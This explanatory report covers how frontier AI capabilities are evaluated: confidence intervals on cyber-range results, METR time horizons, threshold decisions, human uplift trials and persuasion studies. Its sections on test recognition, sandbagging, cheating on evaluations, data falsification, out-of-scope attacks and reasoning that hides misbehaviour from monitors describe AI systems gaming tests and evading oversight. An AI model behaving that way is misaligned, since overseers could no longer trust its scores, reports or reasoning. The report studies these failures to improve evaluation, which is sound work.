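AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few for this difference to show that the newer one is better.

Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that no attempt affects another. A 95% confidence interval then gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The exact version of the calculation, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, finds each end separately. For 3 successes in 10:

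- At the lower end, a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. That happens at a success rate of about 7%.
- At the upper end, a model would get three or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time. That happens at about 65%.

The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 gives about 26% to 88%. Both checkpoints could have the same true success rate, such as 45%, and have scored differently by chance.

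Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it helps to compare the counts directly. One checkpoint succeeded six times and the other three, in 20 attempts altogether. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need some 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint, at up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

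AISI had better grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, because that checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint both scored 3 of 10 on The Last Ones, but either could still be much better than the other.

Small samples matter most when a model fails every time. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 11% of such tests, and the developer might well conclude that it was harmless. An attacker who made 20 attempts with the same model would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

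These intervals cover only chance variation between repeated attempts on one network, The Last Ones. More attempts would narrow them but would not show how a model performs against different networks, such as those of a bank or a hospital. To learn that, evaluators need many different ranges, and AISI had two in May.

Some official evaluators now show this uncertainty. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts each model's success rate on ExploitBench with a 95% interval. This benchmark gives a model a known security flaw and tests whether it can build a working attack from it. The intervals help readers judge whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance, which they can't do from a press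 release that gives only the percentage.

### When models outgrow the test

A test also stops being informative when the best models pass nearly everything in it. METR, a research non-profit, tries to avoid this by measuring how long a task a model can handle. Its evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. They call the task length at which the predicted chance is 50% the model's 50% time horizon.

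The upper end of the curve is reliable only if it is based on long tasks, which are expensive to build. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a model's horizon is measured at 30 hours, METR can conclude that the horizon is long but can't reliably estimate its length.

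Estimates below 16 hours have problems too. The human times are uncertain, and in March METR estimated that correcting for this could cut the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released before Astra, METR found that the result depended heavily on how its staff treated the model's attempts to cheat. A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't apply to others. In a note on the method's limits, METR reported that horizons for computer tasks that rely on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

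AISI hit the same ceiling with its shorter cyber tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps that limit partly because, without it, models succeed so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

Testing models under a deliberate limit is a sensible way to follow a trend. With the limit in place, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. But such a test is a poor way to find out how dangerous a model is, and a developer that relied on one would struggle to meet the EU Code's requirement for proper elicitation. Finding the most a model can do requires a different set-up, even when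 the tasks are the same.

In November, METR published a new collection of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models still have plenty of room to improve on tasks like this. But people have to grade them, which is slower than an automatic check and depends on the graders' taste.

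AISI took the other approach and built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contains no route planted for the attacker to find. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model starts with no login details and must recover a particular administrator's password data.

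The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, with one more cut short by a technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

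The exact confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from about 74% to 100%, so luck is not a serious explanation. However, an error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The result therefore proves a capability under easier conditions than AISI had planned.

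AISI wants readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That is reasonable for the models' skill on this range, since a bigger budget, better software or a human helper could improve their performance. But they might break into a real, well-run company less often. The National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

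### What a standard protocol could fix

The EU wants protocols that are standardised and also reflect the state of the art, and it is hard to meet both requirements. A standard has to stay unchanged long enough for people to agree on it and compare results. But The Last Ones, a cyber range, went from unsolved to solved in April 2026, and the much harder range that followed was solved the first time it was used. Either one would have quickly become outdated as an official cyber test.

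Another weakness of a fixed test is that developers start to tailor their models to it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of developers, customers, funders and regulators to compare public benchmarks with ones that kept their questions and scoring weights private. Privacy narrowed the gap between a model's score and how well it served its customers on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. Because the companies were simulated, these results are hypotheses to test in the real world, but they suggest that privacy alone won't ensure that scores reflect how well models serve customers.

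The Act is better read as calling for a standard method with tasks that change. Existing proposals already cover much of that method. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores across a range of token budgets, state their choices about tools and repeated attempts, and compare models at equal budgets. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a confidence interval to every score and discarding a benchmark's result when contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, reaches 40%. It also proposes marking a property "not applicable" when no suitable test exists, so that nobody confuses a missing measurement with a failure. The framework still needs to be tested in practice.

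Developers, by contrast, are tempted to treat a missing measurement as a pass. A useful protocol would therefore need a rule for retiring tests. A score near the maximum doesn't show how much more the model can do, so the developer should not be able to cite it as evidence that a risk is low. The old test would keep some value for weaker models. A model that fails The Last Ones after serious elicitation probably can't break into a better-defended network either, but this isn't certain because models sometimes fail tasks that people find easy and complete ones that people find hard.

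Under this reading, a developer could change all its tasks from one year to the next and still follow the same standard. The AI Office could check how many attempts the developer made, how large a budget it allowed and whether the test left room for higher scores. It would also need staff who can judge whether the tasks represent the threat, because no protocol determines that.

### Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold

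Heron's 31 break-ins out of 50 put it over its developer's threshold of 25. But if the 50 programs are a fair sample of similar software, the exact interval for its success rate runs from about 47% to 75%, so its true rate could be just under half. With 12 break-ins, the interval would run from about 13% to 38%, and if the elicitation was good, the developer could fairly say that Heron had not reached the threshold. When the interval includes the threshold, the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

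Real thresholds are rarely this tidy. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, describes its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in words. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, when a person has given it only a general goal.

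On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". The company based its announcement on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses in which the model acts on its own.

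OpenAI was right to act at this stage. Showing that a model lacks a capability takes longer than showing that it has one, and the evidence is weaker. A developer that waited for certainty would have to leave the model under its old protections in the meantime, including during the tests.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system,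 and turned them into working attacks.

The perfect score is the least informative part of this evidence, because it could partly reflect memorisation and doesn't show the limit of the model's ability. Results on the newer flaws are better evidence, and results on the unknown flaws are better still, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published.

The evidence still does not fully match the definition. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's public account of the expert tests describes one browser and one operating system. The condition also requires that the model work "without human intervention", which the September announcement paraphrases more loosely as "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI must have judged that success on these targets implied success on many others. That judgement is fair when it leads to more caution, but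 a less careful developer could use the definition's wording to delay the classification until it had tested dozens of systems.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite". The framework has no score that would settle whether a model has reached the threshold, so a developer that wanted a verdict of "not reached" could quote only the Elite result.

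Outside evaluators do not necessarily settle the question either. Later in September, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with five tasks and ten working days of access. METR said it was not trying to verify claims about any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The Zero Energy results became public three months after OpenAI classified and released Astra. They come closer to the second condition than anything in OpenAI's announcement, since AISI gave the models a goal, a hardened network and no planned route. The network was a simulation without defenders, so the match is not exact. But the results agreed with OpenAI's ratings, as the model rated Critical solved the range in every completed run and the model rated High never did.

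## Models that recognise or exploit a test

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves in the test much as it would outside it. When Heron's developer leaves an administrator's password in a nearby file and Heron ignores it, the developer concludes that Heron would also ignore one on a customer's server. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, call this a central assumption behind benchmarks. It can fail in three ways:

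- Heron recognises the password as bait and ignores it for that reason.
- Heron does badly at the hacking test on purpose, so the developer underrates it.
- Heron gets a good score by a route that the testers did not intend, such as copying the answers instead of breaking in.

A model that deliberately underperforms looks less capable than it is, while one that completes a task by an unintended route usually looks more capable. Recognising a test can distort the result in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model that detects a test may try harder to pass it, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because the stakes do not seem real.

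### How testers measure recognition

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model's evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. These figures are the share of test attempts in which the model mentioned a possible test in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

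The rise is large, but the figure counts only cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and because outside researchers often see only part of the reasoning. The count also doesn't show that the model behaved differently. Some mentions are false alarms. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which models wrote that they were in a test in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases of real use. Without a comparable figure for real use, the 20.6% doesn't show how well a model can tell a test from ordinary work.

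Apollo has since found higher rates in other tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

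When a model often recognises that it is being tested, a good result can tell evaluators almost nothing. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on another frontier model for the same reason.

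Testers can also ask a model whether it thinks an exchange is a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) observes that the model's answer does not reveal whether it noticed during the task. A third method uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numerical activity inside the network. Heidari and colleagues built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tried the probes on ordinary conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark.

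In all six open models, the best probe scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The probe's reading for a prompt was also almost unrelated to what the model wrote in reply, with correlations below 0.19. If the probes do detect recognition, most of it is not expressed in the models' answers.

Probes for evaluation awareness may be detecting a prompt's format rather than whether it is a test. Benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable layout, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly respond to that layout and fail on free-form prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same sensitivity to format across more than 30 open models. A model that recognises an exam-style question may therefore not recognise a realistic task as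 a test. These findings weaken earlier work such as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, which took its probes' success on Llama 3.3 as a sign that the model internally represents the difference between testing and use. The same objection applies to Heidari and colleagues' result, since ordinary chats and benchmark questions also differ in format.

### How far recognition changes behaviour

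The most direct experiments keep the task the same and change only the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much more stated awareness than in prior models, but still only modest effects on behaviour.

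A more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, may cheat much less when told that its behaviour is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested the model in an environment where it had a chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment measured behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model was also told about the test, so the result doesn't show whether it would recognise one unaided.

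Broader surveys have found gaps of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, reports an experiment that gave ten mostly older models a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often, by about 5 to 50 percentage points, when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers. These results are compatible, because an audience may affect some of a model's choices and not others, but they mean that testers have no general correction to apply to a score.

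OpenAI's study, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November, compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test checks whether a model stops when it meets a barrier such as an access error. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of the gap people usually fear. They did worse even though they mentioned being in a test far more often there (57.0% to 83.7% of attempts).

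The models' assumptions about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The tasks they misidentified may also have been more confusing, so the difference doesn't prove that misidentifying the test caused the failures. Infobae also reports the researchers' caveats that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and had only six models.

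*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 points higher when the model's reasoning framed a request as a test of following instructions than when it framed it as a test of boundaries. A single percentage for "awareness" combines these cases, even though they push the result in opposite directions.

### Deliberate underperformance

Underperformance, or sandbagging, matters most when a developer wants to show that a model has not reached a threshold. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested models in settings that gave them a reason to score low. In 2,402 of 2,419 samples, the written reasoning discussed the evaluation, and the model answered correctly once researchers replaced that reasoning with a neutral version. This is good evidence that the models chose the wrong answers deliberately.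 Because the researchers supplied the motive, the experiment shows that models can underperform but doesn't show that they do so without being given a reason.

These models also revealed what they were doing, unlike Astra in OpenAI's tests of monitor evasion. OpenAI explains that underperformance is hard to detect from actions alone because a deliberate mistake can look identical to an honest one. If Heron breaks into only 12 of the 50 programs, the developer's confidence interval for its ability is valid only if Heron did its best. More attempts would narrow the interval but would not show whether Heron was trying.

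By contrast, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research when nobody had asked it to, though AISI warns that models may act differently in simulations.

### When a scoring rule decides the finding

In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its collection of software tasks. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

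| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The same attempts produced two figures for Sol, 11.3 hours and over 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lower figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The higher one would mean Sol can do work that takes a person nearly seven working weeks.

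Each rule for scoring shortcuts has a flaw. Counting every shortcut as a failure can understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting shortcuts as successes confuses skill at exploiting a test with skill at the task. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below even the lower High threshold. These conclusions may well be right, but METR's own test provides little evidence for them.

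The same problem could determine whether Heron needs extra safeguards. Suppose that in 8 of its 31 break-ins, Heron had copied the answer from a file. If the developer counts those as failures, Heron has 23 successes in 50 (46%), which is below the threshold of 25. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 62%. If it leaves them out, Heron has 23 successes in 42 (55%), which is also above half. A developer that picks the rule after seeing these figures can therefore choose whether Heron passes the threshold. Fixing the rule in advance prevents that, but METR had a standard rule and still ended up with a number it did not trust.

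The rule matters much less when cheating is rare. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and marked them as wrong, which it says lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of suspect attempts along with the score. Some cheating may also result from the test's design, since METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat.

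### What testers can do about it

Adding detail to a task isn't enough to stop models from recognising it as a test. In open models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. A detailed simulation of an office, for example, won't help if nobody would make the request in real life.

OpenAI instead built its tests from 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When a judge model was asked to pick the real session out of each pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several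 models. Realism makes a test result more relevant, but a model may still recognise the test, and OpenAI warns that a setting which looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Reading transcripts can expose cheating and show what the model thought the test was for. But testers should be careful about excusing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model recognised the test. In AISI's simulated cyber tests, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the setting was fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. However, AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts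 of a real environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds. A model that is careless whenever it suspects it is being tested is dangerous if its suspicions are sometimes wrong.

Of these methods, only examining internal representations might detect recognition that the model never writes down. Testers can also suppress the internal signal to find out whether it affects behaviour. Both techniques require access to the model's internals, and suppression changes the model being tested. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong interventions degraded the answers, and one model sometimes returned nothing.

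Comparing test results with real use is the best check on common behaviour, and OpenAI used it to learn that its warnings test was too pessimistic. But it requires logs of real use, which mainly the developer has. These logs also contain few examples of the rare, severe events that worry governments most, and sessions from a company's own engineers may not resemble those of its customers.

### Written reasoning as evidence

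Most of these methods rely partly on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and less likely to contain incriminating information.

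OpenAI tests how well a model's reasoning reveals its behaviour by having a second model read the reasoning and answer a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Researchers then compare the second model's answer with the known truth. Astra did worse than Sol mainly because its reasoning was shorter, and sometimes almost empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in some tests because the hint changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the hint. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

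Astra was also much better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI says that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text.

This complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved. In the simulated coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, so the fall could be partly because Astra's reasoning revealed less. The fall was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, but this check has the same weakness, because it misses any awareness that a model didn't put into words. Tests that score actions are less vulnerable to this problem. In one, testers planted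 a forbidden target, which Sol attacked in 55.4% of attempts at the highest reasoning effort and Astra never attacked.

METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too, and said that a model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more. Astra has fewer visible faults than Sol, and its reasoning is less informative. Given the tests of actions, the most likely explanation is that Astra behaves better, but the evidence cannot yet show by how much.

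Some outside experts worry less about Astra itself than about the models that will follow it. Astra uses an architecture called a looped Transformer, and Fortune (2026) reports fears that other companies will extend the technique until people can't read their models' reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It says it will accept further loss of monitoring only up to a certain limit, unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead an effort to set an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

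## Experiments with human participants

Capability tests measure what a model does by itself, but many of the misuses that worry governments involve a person who needs a model's help. The results can differ widely, as they did on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Novices who took it with a model's help scored only 28%. Many of them would probably have done better by submitting a good model's answers unchanged. In a real laboratory, the model also can't do the manual work, so its advice is useful only to the extent that the person can carry it out.

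Researchers use the term "uplift" for the help a person gets from a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the term. AI safety researchers mainly ask whether the added capability creates or amplifies a risk. In research on human performance, uplift means any measurable improvement from access to AI, whatever people use it for.

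### How a trial measures uplift

Suppose Heron's developer wants to know whether the model helps novices break into computers. It recruits 200 people with no hacking experience and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. Everyone gets the same target programs, the same amount of time and access to the internet, but only one group gets Heron. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and persistence, so if the Heron group does better by more than chance would explain, Heron is the likely cause.

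The developer should also register in advance what counts as success and how it will analyse the results. Otherwise it can measure twenty outcomes and report only the most favourable one.

The choice of control group changes what the trial measures. If the control group had no internet, the measured effect of Heron would include help that a search engine could have given. If the control group could use last year's model, the trial would measure only what Heron adds beyond that model. Ratios can also mislead, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both doublings.

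Early trials of this kind used written plans, which are easy to collect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet alone. Newer models do much better on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate.

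### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether this advantage carries over to laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone with harmless materials for eight weeks, on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus.

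All participants first took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

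The outcome registered in advance was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did have a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was on one basic skill, where the success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

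Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. This is reasonable evidence of modest help, but it is weaker than a positive main result would have been, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

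Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### What 153 people could detect

"No significant difference" can mean that AI made no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. A trial's power is its chance of producing a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both rates turned out far lower, so the trial lost most of its power.

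The calculation uses the trial's own test, Fisher's exact test, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms:

- With 5 completions among 76 people in the control group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 among 77, or 17%, to count as significantly better.
- A true rate of 17% would not be enough to rely on, since luck would leave the AI group short of 13 about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true rate would have to be about 22%, more than three times the control group's.
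- If AI had really doubled the rate, to 13.2%, the trial would have detected it less than a third of the time.

Hong and colleagues' own estimate is somewhat more favourable, but it still gives only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial cannot rule out either, though it is evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase. A trial would need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from such a low base.

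The trial is therefore not proof that AI doesn't help novices. It did establish how rarely novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

### Why persuasion is easier to measure

AISI and university researchers had far more data for their experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), first released in June, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody was told whether their partner was human.

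The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

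The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Most of the effect had also faded after five to ten months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September, the AI's effect on attitudes among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. These figures come from paid volunteers who agreed to chat with strangers for about 14 minutes, so a campaign that has to win people's attention first would probably achieve less.

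Persuasion is well suited to trials because every conversation yields a measurement within minutes. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, got nine completions from eight weeks of work by 153 people, and their main result depended on those nine. The outcomes that frontier AI laws focus on most are much rarer still. If a model doubled an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a trial would need about 200,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably, assuming anyone were willing to run it.

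Researchers therefore measure a proxy that occurs often enough to count, such as completing a laboratory task, and must then judge how much the results imply about the risk of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

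Choosing better measurements also helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues for recording success at many points along a task instead of a single yes-or-no result. Hong and colleagues saw the most consistent benefit in progress through the steps. The drawback of measuring progress is that someone can get further through a task and still fail to produce anything dangerous.

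### Results that arrive after the model

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. The trial therefore measured uplift from models that their developers had since replaced.

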